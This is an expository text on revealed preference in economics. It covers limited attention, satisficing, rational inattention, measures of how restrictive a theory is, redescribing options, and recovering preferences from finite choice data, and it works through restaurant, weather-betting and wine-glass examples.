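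#### What the two diners reveal

The first diner takes steak from the full menu, but salmon when frogs' legs are missing. He must therefore have noticed the frogs' legs, and he prefers steak to them. Removing salmon from the full menu doesn't change his choice, so there is nothing else to infer. The data don't show whether he prefers salmon or steak, because both of these specifications fit:

- He prefers salmon to steak, but overlooks salmon on the full menu.
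- He prefers steak to salmon, but overlooks steak when the menu offers only salmon and steak.

In each case he likes frogs' legs least and notices everything else. A third ranking, with steak first and salmon last, also fits if he overlooks steak and frogs' legs when either is offered with only salmon.

Limited attention rationalizes the table of the man's choices, but the details of the story favour the explanation from information. The waiter had offered him both salmon and steak, and he had already ordered the salmon when he heard about the frogs' legs, so neither specification in the list is a believable account of him.

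Limited attention is more plausible for shoppers. Masatlioglu and colleagues treat the pattern in the dinner data as an example of the *attraction effect*, in which adding an inferior product draws buyers to a similar but better one. The camera survey showed this effect when camera C made B more popular. An experiment by Lehmann and Pan (1994) suggests that new products have this effect partly by changing which products people consider.

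We can infer from the cycle data only that the second diner prefers salmon to steak. She takes salmon from the full menu but switches to frogs' legs when steak is removed, so she must have noticed the steak. Frogs' legs could be anywhere in her ranking. If they are her favourite, she overlooks them whenever steak is on the menu. If they are her least favourite, she overlooks salmon when the only other dish is frogs' legs.

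#### What the theory rules out

Limited attention can rationalize every choice function on three options, so a test needs at least four. Suppose a diner chooses salmon from {salmon, steak, frogs' legs}, but frogs' legs when steak is missing. The theory implies that he prefers salmon to steak. If he also chooses steak from {salmon, steak, lobster}, but lobster when salmon is missing, it implies that he prefers steak to salmon as well, which is impossible. The theory can rationalize a choice function if and only if the preferences inferred in this way never form a cycle.

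Limited attention can rationalize some behaviour that the theories of shortlists and justification cannot. One example is the violation of Weak WARP in which adding frogs' legs makes a diner switch from salmon to steak, and then adding lobster makes him switch back. He might prefer steak, but notice it only when frogs' legs are available and lobster is not. Teppan and Felfernig (2009) found something similar in an experiment with two products, where adding an inferior version of each led people to choose as if neither inferior version were there.

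#### Inferring what is good for someone

Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed a way to judge what is good for people without a theory of how people choose. By their criterion, y is better for someone than x if she sometimes chooses y when x is available but never chooses x when y is available. Masatlioglu and colleagues use a supermarket example to show that this criterion can give the wrong answer.

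Say the supermarket sells four breakfast cereals. The customer likes granola best, then porridge, then cornflakes, then muesli. She visits only the first aisle, which has room for two products. Muesli and cornflakes go there whenever they are in stock. Porridge goes there only when muesli is out of stock, because their boxes are too large to share an aisle. Granola goes there only if there is still space.

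| In stock | In the first aisle | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| all four | muesli, cornflakes | cornflakes |
| all but muesli | cornflakes, porridge | porridge |
| porridge, granola | porridge, granola | granola |

She never takes porridge when muesli is in stock, because the porridge is then in the second aisle. If these are the only two products, she takes muesli. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore implies that muesli is better for her than porridge. A model of limited attention correctly implies that she prefers porridge. Her choice changes when muesli sells out, so she prefers cornflakes to muesli. It changes again when cornflakes sell out, so she prefers porridge to cornflakes, and therefore to muesli.

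But the correct inference depends on how the customer chooses. Her choices may also reveal nothing about her preferences. If they satisfy WARP, she may be considering every option and choosing the one she likes best, or she may notice only the option she takes. To learn more, an observer needs other evidence, such as a record of her eye movements, or a stronger assumption about attention.

Different assumptions lead to different conclusions about the two diners. If they always notice at least two dishes, their choices from pairs reveal all their preferences. The first diner must then prefer salmon to steak and overlook salmon on the full menu, and no ranking fits the second diner's choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues also discuss a condition studied by Lleras and others, under which shoppers who notice a product on a crowded shelf would still notice it if some of the other products were removed.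 The first diner must notice steak on the full menu, since he chooses it there. Under this condition he also notices it in {salmon, steak}, where he chooses salmon, so he must prefer salmon.

### Preferences the agent fails to perceive

Someone can notice every option and still fail to see which is best. Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option. He suggested that they *satisfice*, taking an option that is good enough.

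The simplest satisficer has a fixed standard, like the shopper who buys the first item on a list that is good enough. Rubinstein and Salant show that if she takes the last item when none is good enough, the set of items she might take across all orders of the list satisfies WARP. A ranking with two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, accounts for that set.

In Tyson's version, the standard can change with the menu. The agent has a utility function *f*, and for each menu *A* a threshold *θ*(*A*) that is no higher than the utility of the best option on it. She is willing to take any option *x* for which

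> *f*(*x*) ≥ *θ*(*A*).

If the threshold always equals the utility of the best option, she maximizes utility.

Tyson explains the thresholds by supposing that the agent doesn't perceive all her preferences. She rejects an option only when she perceives that another on the menu is better. Perceiving preferences gets harder as the menu grows, so Tyson assumes that if she perceives a preference on one menu, she also perceives it on any smaller menu that contains both options.

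Suppose a tenant is choosing among four flats, which have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for her. When all four are available, she perceives only that the worst flat is worse than the others, so she would take any of the other three. Her threshold is 1. If the worst flat is let to someone else, the choice becomes simpler, and she perceives that the best flat is better than the other two. Her threshold rises to 3. She would therefore take the flat with a utility of 1 from the longer list but not from the shorter one, which violates condition alpha.

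Tyson proves that, with finitely many options, this theory rationalizes an agent's choices if and only if they satisfy two conditions. First, her choices from pairs must not form a cycle. Second, if a menu grows and she would still take at least one of the old options, she must still be willing to take every option she would have taken before. It follows that when a menu grows, her threshold either does not rise, or rises above the utility of everything on the old menu. Jon Elster had challenged satisficing theorists to explain why people have the standards they do, and Tyson offers this theory as an answer.

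The theory can rationalize the dinner data if the table shows only what the man happened to take, but not if it lists everything he would be willing to take. On the first reading, he may prefer salmon to steak and steak to frogs' legs, but be unable to see the difference between salmon and steak when there are three dishes to compare. He would then take either, and on this occasion he took steak. On the second reading, he rejects salmon on the full menu, so he must perceive that some other dish is better. He would also perceive this when offered only salmon and that dish, but he takes salmon from both of its pairs.

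If we read the cycle data as a full list of what the second diner would take, they violate the condition on pairs. No single ranking can contain all the preferences she perceives there.

Tyson's assumption about smaller menus fails when menus carry information. When her acquaintance offers heroin as well as tea, Sen's guest sees that she would rather go home than have tea, which she does not see when offered only tea.

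### Paying for information

The man in the restaurant learns about the kitchen without effort. In theories of *rational inattention*, people decide how much to find out by weighing the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. Their choices can therefore depend on the menu even when the menu carries no information.

A tourist can visit a museum, go to the beach or go surfing. The museum is worth 5 to her in any weather. The beach is worth 10 on a calm day and 0 on a stormy one. Surfing is worth 8 on a stormy day and 0 on a calm one. The chance of a calm day is 0.4. She can find out the weather in advance, but the time and trouble this takes lowers her payoff by 2.5.

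| Menu | Best expected utility without checking | Expected utility if she checks, less the cost | What she does on a calm day |
|---|---|---|---|
| museum, beach | 5 | 4.5 | museum, without checking |
| beach, surfing | 4.8 | 6.3 | checks, then beach |
| museum, surfing | 5 | 4.3 | museum, without checking |
| museum, beach, surfing | 5 | 6.3 | checks, then beach |

On calm days, these choices have the same pattern as the dinner data. Being able to surf makes the weather matter more to her decision, even though it gives her no information about the weather. She therefore checks the weather, and goes to the beach if it's calm.

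An observer who recorded only the agent's choices would see her sometimes go to the beach and sometimes go surfing from the same menu, for no apparent reason. Recording the weather as well would let the observer work out that she had checked it.

Ordinary choice data don't separate what people like from what they perceive, as Caplin points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (2016). Tests of rational inattention therefore use richer data. The experimenter knows the state of the world, sets the payoff of each act in each state, and records how often the subject chooses each act in each state. For example, a screen might show 100 red and blue balls, of which either 51 or 49 are red, and the subject wins a prize for saying correctly which colour is more common. She can count carefully or take a quick look. The experimenter knows the right answer and the prize, but can't observe what information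 she gathers or how much effort it takes her.

#### Two conditions

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) gives a two-condition test for whether any such information and costs could account for a subject's choices.

The first is that she makes the best use of whatever information she has. If she takes act *a* in some proportion of cases, no other act *b* would have paid more on average in those same cases. Write *μ*(*s*) for the probability of state *s*, *P*(*a*|*s*) for how often she takes act *a* in that state, and *u* for the payoff. Then for every pair of acts,

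> the sum over all states of *μ*(*s*) *P*(*a*|*s*) [*u*(*a*, *s*) − *u*(*b*, *s*)] must be at least 0.

Suppose there are two equally likely states and two acts, each of which pays 10 in its own state and nothing in the other. A subject takes act 1 with probability 0.4 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. For act 1 the sum is

> 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 2 − 3 = −1.

When she takes act 1, she is right only 40% of the time. Switching to act 2 in those cases would raise her average payoff from 4 to 6, and so would switching to act 1 when she takes act 2. No information, however hard to acquire, can rationalize these choices. If she knew nothing about the state, she would choose each act equally often in both states. Her choices differ between states, so she must know something, but she uses it to pick the act that is more likely to be wrong.

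Rubinstein and Salant describe a man who makes a similar mistake by always choosing what makes him least happy. In the experiment, an observer can detect the mistake because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can assume that the subject would rather win than lose.

The second condition is that she couldn't have done better in total by swapping the information she used across problems with different payoffs. Suppose she is right 80% of the time when the prize is 10, but only 70% of the time when it is 20. Her expected payoffs are 8 and 14, a total of 22. Swapping the information would have given her 7 and 16, a total of 23, for the same total cost, so no cost of information can explain why she attended more closely when the prize was smaller.

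If the percentages are the other way round, her choices are consistent with the theory. With a prize of 10, the better information would have increased her expected payoff by 1, and she didn't get it. With a prize of 20, it increased her expected payoff by 2, and she did get it. Its extra cost to her must therefore be between 1 and 2.

Rational inattention can also explain why people have consideration sets. Caplin, Dean and Leahy show in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* that agents who choose optimally what to learn may ignore some options altogether. For example, someone who doubts that a restaurant is any good may never read its reviews.

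#### Do people attend rationally?

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) report that laboratory subjects respond to incentives as rational inattention predicts. But the subjects' choices don't fit the theory economists use most often in applied work, in which the cost of information is proportional to how much it reduces *Shannon entropy*, a measure of uncertainty.

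In the example with two acts, this assumption implies that doubling the prize squares the odds of being right. A subject who is right 70% of the time for a prize of 10 has odds of 7 to 3, so for a prize of 20 her odds should be 49 to 9, or about 84%. The assumption also implies that only the probabilities of the states matter, not how alike they look. If two states are equally likely, it should be no harder to learn whether a screen shows 49 or 51 red balls than whether it shows 10 or 90. Dean and Neligh found that the data were fitted better by a more general cost function, which allows a more flexible response to incentives and lets some states be harder to tell apart than others.

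Another group of theories assumes that people have a fixed capacity for attention, whatever the stakes. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) give the first general test of these theories. If a subject's capacity is fixed, any information she uses in one problem is also available to her in the others, so she should never be able to increase her payoff in one problem by using the information she used in another. Someone who is right 70% of the time for a prize of 10 and 80% for a prize of 20 fails this test, because she could have been right 80% of the time in both. Caplin and colleagues applied the test to existing experiments that varied the reward for being correct, and found strong evidence that participants failed it. Costly information can explain such choices, since a larger prize makes closer attention worthwhile.

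Passing Caplin and Dean's test shows only that some cost of information would make the choices optimal. It is harder to show that people correctly weigh the benefits of attention against its actual cost to them.

Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, varied the reward for accuracy and measured how much people would pay to make a task easier. Suppose an easier version of a task raises someone's chance of success from 60% to 80%. Each extra dollar of reward should then make the easier version worth about 20 cents more to her. In every experiment, people would pay more when the reward was higher, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly understood how much effort attention takes them. Experience and feedback didn't necessarily correct this.

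Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, tested the theory on millions of moves from online chess games. Thinking longer leads to a better move now but leaves less time for later ones, so a player who divides her attention optimally should stop when these two effects balance. Highly skilled players did this, but weaker players spent too long on their moves. Players also departed further from rational inattention when they had less time.

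## When is a rationalization so easy that it says nothing?

Limited attention can rationalize every complete record of choices from three options, and so can the theory that people choose what they can justify. Fitting the dinner data or the cycle data is therefore no evidence for either theory, because anyone could have predicted that both would fit before seeing the choices. How much a good fit supports a theory depends on which other choices the theory would also have fitted.

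### Counting what a theory allows

There are eight ways to choose from the three pairs of dishes. In six of them the choices form a ranking, so one dish wins both its pairs. In the other two they form a cycle, and no dish does. Each of the eight can go with any of three choices from the full menu, which makes 24 choice functions. How many of these a theory allows follows from its axiom:

- **Preference maximization allows 6.** WARP requires the dish chosen from the full menu to win both its pairs. Exactly one dish qualifies in each of the six ranked patterns, and none qualifies in a cycle.
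- **Shortlists allow 12.** Expansion requires a dish that wins both its pairs to be the choice from the full menu. This settles the choice in the six ranked patterns, but leaves all three dishes open in each of the two cycles, which adds another six. Weak WARP restricts only menus that lie between a pair and some larger menu, and with three dishes there are none.
- **Justification allows 24.** Weak WARP is the theory's only condition if the preference need not be transitive, so with three dishes nothing is left to violate.
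- **Limited attention allows 24.** The preferences an observer infers must not form a cycle. With three dishes, all these inferences come from removing a dish from the full menu, and they all place the dish chosen there above some other dish. They cannot form a cycle.

Suppose a diner chooses salmon over steak, and either of them over frogs' legs, but chooses frogs' legs when all three are available. Limited attention can rationalize even these choices. It implies that frogs' legs are his favourite dish and that he fails to notice them whenever the menu has only one other dish.

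With a fourth option, the theories are easier to tell from one that rules nothing out. Preference maximization allows only 24 of the 20,736 choice functions, or about one in 860. Weak WARP, which ruled out nothing with three options, rules out more than half. With five options, preference maximization allows 120 of about 310 billion choice functions. For the other theories, counting the allowed functions by hand soon becomes impractical. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) uses constraint programming, a computational method for finding solutions that satisfy a set of conditions, to assess how much behaviour shortlists and limited attention can explain and how much they permit.

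Whether behaviour looks anomalous also depends on what a theory permits. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) tests whether people choose a default option more often than a theory allows. Its experimental data showed strong overload when compared with random utility, in which each person in a population maximizes some ranking, but none when compared with a population of people who use shortlists.

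### A ranking for every occasion

Kalai and colleagues call a list of rankings a *rationalization by multiple rationales* if every choice the agent makes is the best option on its menu according to at least one ranking in the list. The rankings have no ties, and the agent may use any of them on any menu.

Every choice function has a rationalization of this kind, because one can write down a ranking for each option, with that option at the top, and explain each choice by the ranking that puts the chosen option first. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask how short the list of rankings can be, and use the smallest number needed as a score. A score of 1 means that the agent maximizes a single preference, and the higher the score, the less informative the explanation.

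With *N* options, the score is at most *N* − 1. We can pick any option *b* that the agent doesn't choose from the full menu and, for each other option, write a ranking that puts that option first and *b* second. If the agent chooses something other than *b* from a menu, the ranking headed by her choice explains it. If she chooses *b*, the menu can't be the full one, so at least one other option is missing. *b* is then the best available option in the ranking headed by that missing option.

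For the dinner data, let *b* be salmon, which the diner doesn't take from the full menu. The two rankings are then

> steak, salmon, frogs' legs

> frogs' legs, salmon, steak.

The first ranking accounts for every choice except the salmon from {salmon, steak}, and the second accounts for that one. The same method works for any choice function on three options, so a theorist who may choose two rankings and decide which one applies to each menu can rationalize all 24 such functions.

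#### How common are low scores?

A score of 2 is therefore unimpressive with three options, but it would be impressive with thirty. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options grows, the share of choice functions that need fewer than *N* − 1 rankings falls towards zero. Their proof gives an upper limit on this share, which is useless for small sets because it only falls below 100% at around 20 options. The limit then drops quickly. With exactly 20 options it is about 0.16%, so more than 99.8% of choice functions need the full 19 rankings.

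The man in the restaurant would still score 2 with a much longer menu, as long as he used one ranking whenever frogs' legs were available and another whenever they weren't. Two rankings are also typically needed for someone who does the most moral thing unless it would leave her too badly off, in which case she does what is best for herself. Her score would fall to 1 if she instead did what is best for herself only when none of her options was moral enough. A single ranking would then cover all her choices, with the sufficiently moral options first, in order of how moral they are, and the rest after them, in order of how much they benefit her.

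The score is a poor guide to other procedures. Someone who always takes the second-best option by a fixed ranking needs log₂ *N* rankings, rounded up, which is nine for 400 options. A voter who always picks the median candidate on a scale from left to right needs more than 280 rankings for 400 candidates. This is close to what someone choosing at random would need, although the voter's rule takes one line to state. Kalai and colleagues think the median rule may be better explained by two opposed considerations that the voter balances every time. Their method can't represent this because it uses a single ranking to explain each choice.

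They also call their approach crude, since the explanation of the dinner is appealing partly because it's easy to say when each ranking applies. But even this simplicity doesn't distinguish the two diners. The second diner's choices fit the ranking salmon, steak, frogs' legs when steak is on the menu, and she puts frogs' legs above salmon when it isn't. The rule for when she switches is as short as the first diner's, but she lacks a reason to compare the other two dishes differently when steak is on the menu.

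### Describing the options again

WARP compares menus that have two options in common, so to apply it we must decide which options are the same. The first diner violates it because he takes salmon from {salmon, steak} and steak from the full menu. If we treat "steak with frogs' legs on the menu" as a different option from "steak without frogs' legs on the menu", and do the same for salmon, the two menus no longer share any options and the violation disappears. In a 2001 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues say that the diner violates rationality if the options are just names of dishes, and that adding quality to the description restores rationality.

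But this would rationalize any diner's choices. If each dish counts as a new option on every menu, the four menus contain nine options in total and none appears twice, so no choice can violate WARP. Preference maximization would then allow all 24 possible records, and we would learn nothing about a diner's choices from the fact that they fit the theory.

#### Broome's constraint

The philosopher John Broome discussed this problem in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, using the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between staying at home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences form the same cycle as the second diner's. Maurice can reply that staying at home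 when he has turned down Rome is a different option from staying at home when he has turned down mountaineering. If he is right, there is no cycle.

Broome proposed limiting such replies by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Maurice's defence succeeds if it is rational to care about the cowardice of staying at home. Otherwise, rationality requires him to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and his preferences are intransitive.

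This leads to different verdicts on the two diners. It's clearly rational to prefer a steak from a good kitchen to one from a doubtful kitchen, so the first diner can count the two steaks as different options. Nobody has suggested what could make frogs' legs worth more when steak is off the menu, so the second diner's choices remain a violation until somebody does.

Broome was arguing more broadly against a view associated with David Hume, that we can criticize preferences as irrational for being inconsistent with each other but not for what they are about. He argued that this position is unstable because, without some limit on what people may rationally care about, any preferences can pass as consistent, so requiring consistency alone rules nothing out.

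A follower of Hume will object that the proposal makes a test of consistency depend on a judgement about values. Two observers who agree on everything Maurice would choose, but disagree about whether cowardice matters, will disagree about whether he has contradicted himself. Broome accepts this. It is hard for economists to accept, though, because many of them valued WARP as a condition they could check without taking a view on what people ought to want.

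The proposal also fits poorly with the economists' kind of rationalizing, which aims to account for choices without approving of them. Suppose a hotel guest takes the cheapest room unless its number is 13, and that it isn't rational to care about the number. Broome's principle then treats room 13 and an otherwise identical room 15 as the same outcome, so the guest's behaviour looks erratic. But anyone who wants to predict his bookings should treat the two rooms as different, however foolish his reason. One could instead distinguish options by whatever the agent actually cares about. But if the only evidence that he cares about something is that it would make his choices consistent, the test again rules nothing out.

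Redescription also creates pairs of options that no one could ever choose between. Maurice can't choose between staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down the mountains, because what he turned down depends on the menu he had. A complete ranking must still compare the two. Broome calls preferences between such options non-practical, and no record of choices could directly reveal them.

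#### Listing the properties first

Dietrich and List offer a way to limit redescription without judging what it's rational to care about. The theorist lists the properties that might matter to the agent, which can be as silly as the smell of chocolate, and then tests whether her choices fit that list. Dietrich and List deny that the list is ad hoc, since it makes explicit the theorist's hypothesis about how the agent tells options apart. The theorist can then test, for example, whether someone's choices between cars fit a list of colour properties alone, or only a list that also includes prestige.

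The list determines which choices can count against the theory. Dietrich and List point out that choices from two menus can conflict only if the menus themselves have the same listed properties. Each property of menus that the theorist adds therefore removes some possible conflicts. For the three dishes, one can count what happens as the list grows:

| Listed besides the name of each dish | Choice functions allowed |
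|---|---|
| nothing | 6 |
| whether frogs' legs are on the menu | 10 |
| the same for frogs' legs and steak | 16 |
| the same for all three dishes | 24 |

In the second row, the three menus with frogs' legs must all fit one ranking, which leaves five possible patterns. The choice from {salmon, steak} is free, so the total is 5 × 2 = 10. These ten include the dinner data but not the cycle data, which fit only when the list mentions steak. Saying that the diner responds to frogs' legs is therefore a real claim, because a different diner's choices could have refuted it.

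The theorist can fit fewer choice functions because she writes the list before seeing the choices. If she may mention one dish, she can fit 10 of the 24 choice functions when she has to name the dish in advance, and 18 when she can wait to see the choices. Luce and Raiffa's story gives a reason to mention frogs' legs that doesn't come from the first diner's choices, so it rules out naming the dish to fit them.

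### Charging for flexibility

Reinhard Selten's 1991 measure of *predictive success*, which Manzini and Mariotti applied to the students who chose payment plans, is

> *m* = *h* − *a*,

where *h* is the hit rate, the share of observed subjects whose behaviour the theory allows, and *a* is the area, the share of all possible behaviour that it allows. A theory that allows everything has *h* = 1 and *a* = 1, so it scores 0 whatever people do. A theory that allows nothing also scores 0. If people chose completely at random, the hit rate would tend towards the area and every theory would score about 0.

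With three options, limited attention and justification therefore always score 0, and preference maximization scores the share of people it fits minus 0.25. The amount subtracted shrinks as the data become more demanding. For preference maximization, it is only about 0.001 with four options.

Selten's measure depends only on which data a theory fits exactly, so it can hide large differences between theories. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026) illustrate this in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* with data that consist of two numbers between 0 and 1, so each possible data set is a point in a square. One model requires the second number to be larger than the first, so it allows the half of the square above the diagonal. Another divides the square into a fine grid and allows every other cell, like the black squares on a chessboard. Both models allow an area of 0.5. But every possible data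 set is very close to a point that the chessboard model allows, while some are far from any point that the first model allows.

A second problem arises with theories that have a formula and a few adjustable numbers, or parameters. Einsiedler (2026) notes in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that the exact predictions of such a theory have zero area, like a curve drawn on a page. Selten's measure therefore treats all these theories as maximally restrictive, even if some can come close to almost any data.

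#### Restrictiveness and completeness

Fudenberg and colleagues measure flexibility by how closely a model can approximate data that a computer has made up. The analyst first decides which data sets are eligible, for example only those in which people value a better lottery more highly. She draws many eligible data sets at random, fits the model to each as closely as possible, and records the remaining error. She does the same with a simple baseline that has nothing to adjust. Then

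> restrictiveness = (model's average error on the made-up data) / (baseline's average error on the made-up data).

A restrictiveness of 0 means the model can match any eligible data, and 1 means it does no better than the baseline. In the square example, the model above the diagonal scores about 0.30 and the chessboard about 0.02.

Ruling things out is no virtue if the theory rules out what people really do. The second measure, *completeness*, therefore uses real data:

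> completeness = (baseline's error − model's error) / (baseline's error − lowest achievable error).

Completeness is the share of the possible improvement on the baseline that the model achieves. In the 2020 version of the paper, Fudenberg and colleagues report an error of 98.32 for a baseline, 63.75 for cumulative prospect theory and 61.87 for the best available prediction. The theory reduces the error by 34.57 points and the best available prediction reduces it by 36.45, so the theory is 95% complete.

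Those figures come from an experiment in which 179 people stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as each of 25 lotteries. The baseline was the lottery's average payoff. The published paper compares prospect theory with *disappointment aversion*, in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than what they think the lottery is worth. It also applies the measures to the first moves people make in unfamiliar games. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. In *logit level-1*, they tend to choose whatever does best against an opponent who moves at random.

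| Model | Behaviour | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | valuing lotteries | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Disappointment aversion | valuing lotteries | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | first moves in games | 1 | 0.992 | 0.436 |
| Logit level-1 | first moves in games | 1 | 0.970 | 0.727 |

Prospect theory's 95% is less impressive given its restrictiveness of 0.28. Although it has only three parameters, it would have come fairly close to almost any valuations that respect the rule about better lotteries. Logit level-1 explains less of the behaviour in its own field, but it fits almost none of the made-up data well, so its success is much harder to attribute to flexibility.

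The measures can also be used to identify which parts of a theory are worth including. The parameter of prospect theory that controls the curvature of the distorted probabilities adds a lot of completeness and reduces restrictiveness only a little. The parameter that raises or lowers the whole curve does the opposite. In a third application, to the take-up of small loans in 43 Indian villages, a detailed model of how news spreads through a village was both less restrictive (0.93 against 0.98) and less complete (0.07 against 0.26) than a straight-line prediction from how well connected the village's leaders were.

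Fudenberg and colleagues don't combine the two measures into one score, because they think how to weigh one against the other is partly a matter of taste. They recommend rejecting a model only if another is better on both. Other researchers have since used restrictiveness to compare models of bargaining, consumer demand and how people react to information.

A theory's restrictiveness score depends on the set of situations it is applied to. Prospect theory scores 0.28 for lotteries with two outcomes, 0.57 for a set with three and 0.83 for a set with six. Similarly, Weak WARP starts to exclude behaviour only once there is a fourth option. *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) finds that models look more restrictive over a continuous range of situations than over a finite set of observations. The choice of eligible data could also affect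 the score, but it made little difference for prospect theory. When Fudenberg and colleagues dropped the rule about better lotteries, the theory's restrictiveness only rose from 0.28 to 0.29.

Einsiedler objects that these measures score a theory at whichever parameter values fit the data best, although nobody who uses prospect theory regards all values as equally likely. Decades of estimates indicate roughly what the values should be, and those expectations are part of the theory. Einsiedler therefore draws parameter values from a distribution based on earlier studies, without fitting anything to the new data. On valuations of lotteries from the same experiment, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, expected utility kept 85%, and disappointment aversion kept 3%.

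Scored this way, prospect theory also ruled out about as much behaviour as disappointment aversion did, and predicted far better. The formula alone excludes little behaviour, and most of the theory's restrictions come from the values researchers expect its parameters to have.

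## If several theories fit the same choices, how can they be told apart?

Theories that each rule out a lot of behaviour can still fit the same choices. Information, limited attention and justification all rationalize the dinner data, but they explain the man's switch to steak differently. People who accept the same theory may also disagree about the details. For example, two supporters of limited attention could disagree about the man's tastes, because the theory fits his choices whether he prefers salmon or steak. More choices of the same kind can sometimes settle a disagreement within a theory, but settling one between theories usually takes a different kind of evidence.

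### Belief or utility?

When an agent maximizes expected utility, her choices between bets depend only on the products of her probabilities and utilities. An observer can therefore raise a probability and lower the matching utility so that their product stays the same, without changing any prediction.

Suppose Clara thinks the probability of rain is 1/2, and her utility for a prize is its value in euros. Dora thinks the probability is 1/3, but money is worth twice as much to her when it rains, perhaps because she then needs taxis.

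| Bet | Clara's expected utility | Dora's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| €15 if it rains | 1/2 × 15 = 7.5 | 1/3 × 30 = 10 |
| €6 in any weather | 6 | 1/3 × 12 + 2/3 × 6 = 8 |
| €9 if it stays dry | 1/2 × 9 = 4.5 | 2/3 × 9 = 6 |

If a bet pays *r* in rain and *d* in dry weather, its expected utility is (*r* + *d*)/2 for Clara and 2(*r* + *d*)/3 for Dora. Dora's figure is always 4/3 of Clara's, so they rank all bets the same way, and nobody could tell from a record of bets which of them had made the bets. Someone who gave rain any other probability between 0 and 1 would also bet like Clara if the value of money to her differed between rain and dry weather by the right ratio. If she gave rain a probability of 1/10, for example, money would have to be worth nine times as much to her in the rain.

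The usual way to remove the ambiguity is to assume *state-independent utility*, meaning that an outcome has the same utility in every state. This excludes Dora's utilities and leaves 1/2 as the only probability of rain that fits the bets. Savage's theory attributes state-independent utilities to the agent, but his axioms don't establish that she has them. They require the agent to rank prizes the same way in every state, and Dora does, since she prefers more money to less in any weather. She satisfies all of Savage's axioms, because she makes the same choices as Clara.

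The assumption is sometimes clearly false. In a 1971 letter to Savage, Robert Aumann described a man whose beloved wife has an even chance of surviving an operation. The man would rather win $100 if she lives than $100 if a coin lands heads, because money would mean little to him without her. An observer who assumed state-independent utility would conclude that he thinks her survival is more likely than heads. Savage replied that the outcomes could include the wife's health. But the man would then have to rank acts under which she dies in the operation and is still restored to him. Nobody can offer him such acts, so no choice could reveal these preferences, just as none could reveal the ones Broome called non-practical.

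The information-based explanation of the dinner data is ambiguous in the same way. In that explanation, the kitchen had a 0.4 chance of being good, but a chance of 0.25 fits equally well if the man values every dish twice as much in a good restaurant. When only salmon and steak are available, salmon is then worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25 and steak 0.25 × 20 = 5, which is the same ratio as before.

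Evidence from outside the bets can help. Clara and Dora are each indifferent between €10 if it rains and €10 if it stays dry. Now a forecaster they both trust announces that the probability of rain is 1/2. Clara has learned nothing and remains indifferent. Dora raises her probability from 1/3 to 1/2, and so starts to prefer the bet on rain. (The test depends on Dora adopting the forecaster's figure as her own.)

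### When more choices settle a preference

In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, an experimenter called Alice offers a subject called Bob one pair of options after another. She wants to learn his preferences over all the options, including those she never offers him. After each choice, she estimates his preferences by picking some preference that fits all his choices so far. The question is whether her estimates approach his true preferences as he makes more choices.

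*Preference Identification* shows that Alice's estimates may not approach Bob's preference as she gets more answers, even if the complete infinite list of answers would reveal it exactly. Suppose the options are amounts of wine from an empty glass (0) to a full one (1), and Bob always prefers more. Alice works through all the pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who had every answer, and who assumed that Bob's preference makes no sudden jumps, could deduce that he likes a full glass at least as much as an empty one. But after any finite number of answers, there is a smallest amount that Alice has asked about. She can fit a utility function that starts very high at zero, drops sharply before it reaches that amount, and rises from there on. This function fits all Bob's choices but ranks an empty glass above a full one. As Alice asks more questions, she has to move the drop closer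 to zero, but she can always keep it. If she chooses her estimates carelessly, they can even approach indifference among all the options, whatever Bob's preference is.

To guarantee success, Alice has to limit the preferences she considers and choose her questions well. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* gives these conditions, along with a technical one on the set of options:

- Every preference she considers is locally strict, which excludes broad regions of indifference.
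- The set of preferences she considers is *closed*. If some of them get closer and closer to a further preference, that one must be in the set as well.
- Her questions include options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and she eventually asks about every pair of the options she uses.

The wine example violates the condition that the set is closed. As the plunge moves towards zero, the estimates approach a preference that ranks an empty glass equal to every other amount, and this preference isn't locally strict.

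When the conditions hold, any two different preferences in Alice's set disagree about at least one of her questions, so each false hypothesis eventually conflicts with one of Bob's answers. Her estimates converge to a single preference, no matter which of the preferences that fit his answers she picks at each stage. They converge even though Bob names only one option per pair and Alice can't tell whether he would have been equally happy with the other.

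The result also holds if Bob sometimes picks the worse option, as long as he is always more likely to pick the better one. Alice draws pairs at random and chooses the preference that conflicts with the fewest of his answers. If the draws can come from anywhere in the set of options and Bob is almost never indifferent between the two options drawn, her estimate is increasingly likely to be close to his true preference as she draws more pairs. She doesn't need to know how often he makes mistakes or on which pairs.

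The number of answers Alice needs depends on how close false preferences can come to predicting Bob's choices as well as his true one does. Suppose his true preference correctly predicts 80% of his choices, and among the preferences that differ from it by more than Alice can tolerate, the best predicts 75%. If the best predicted 77.5% instead, the gap would be half as large, and the number of answers that guarantees a given accuracy would be about four times as large. This holds for families of preferences that aren't too flexible, such as expected utility. Utility functions are harder to recover than preferences. *Preference Identification* finds that every estimate of Bob's preference converges under its conditions, but only carefully selected estimates of his utility are sure to converge.

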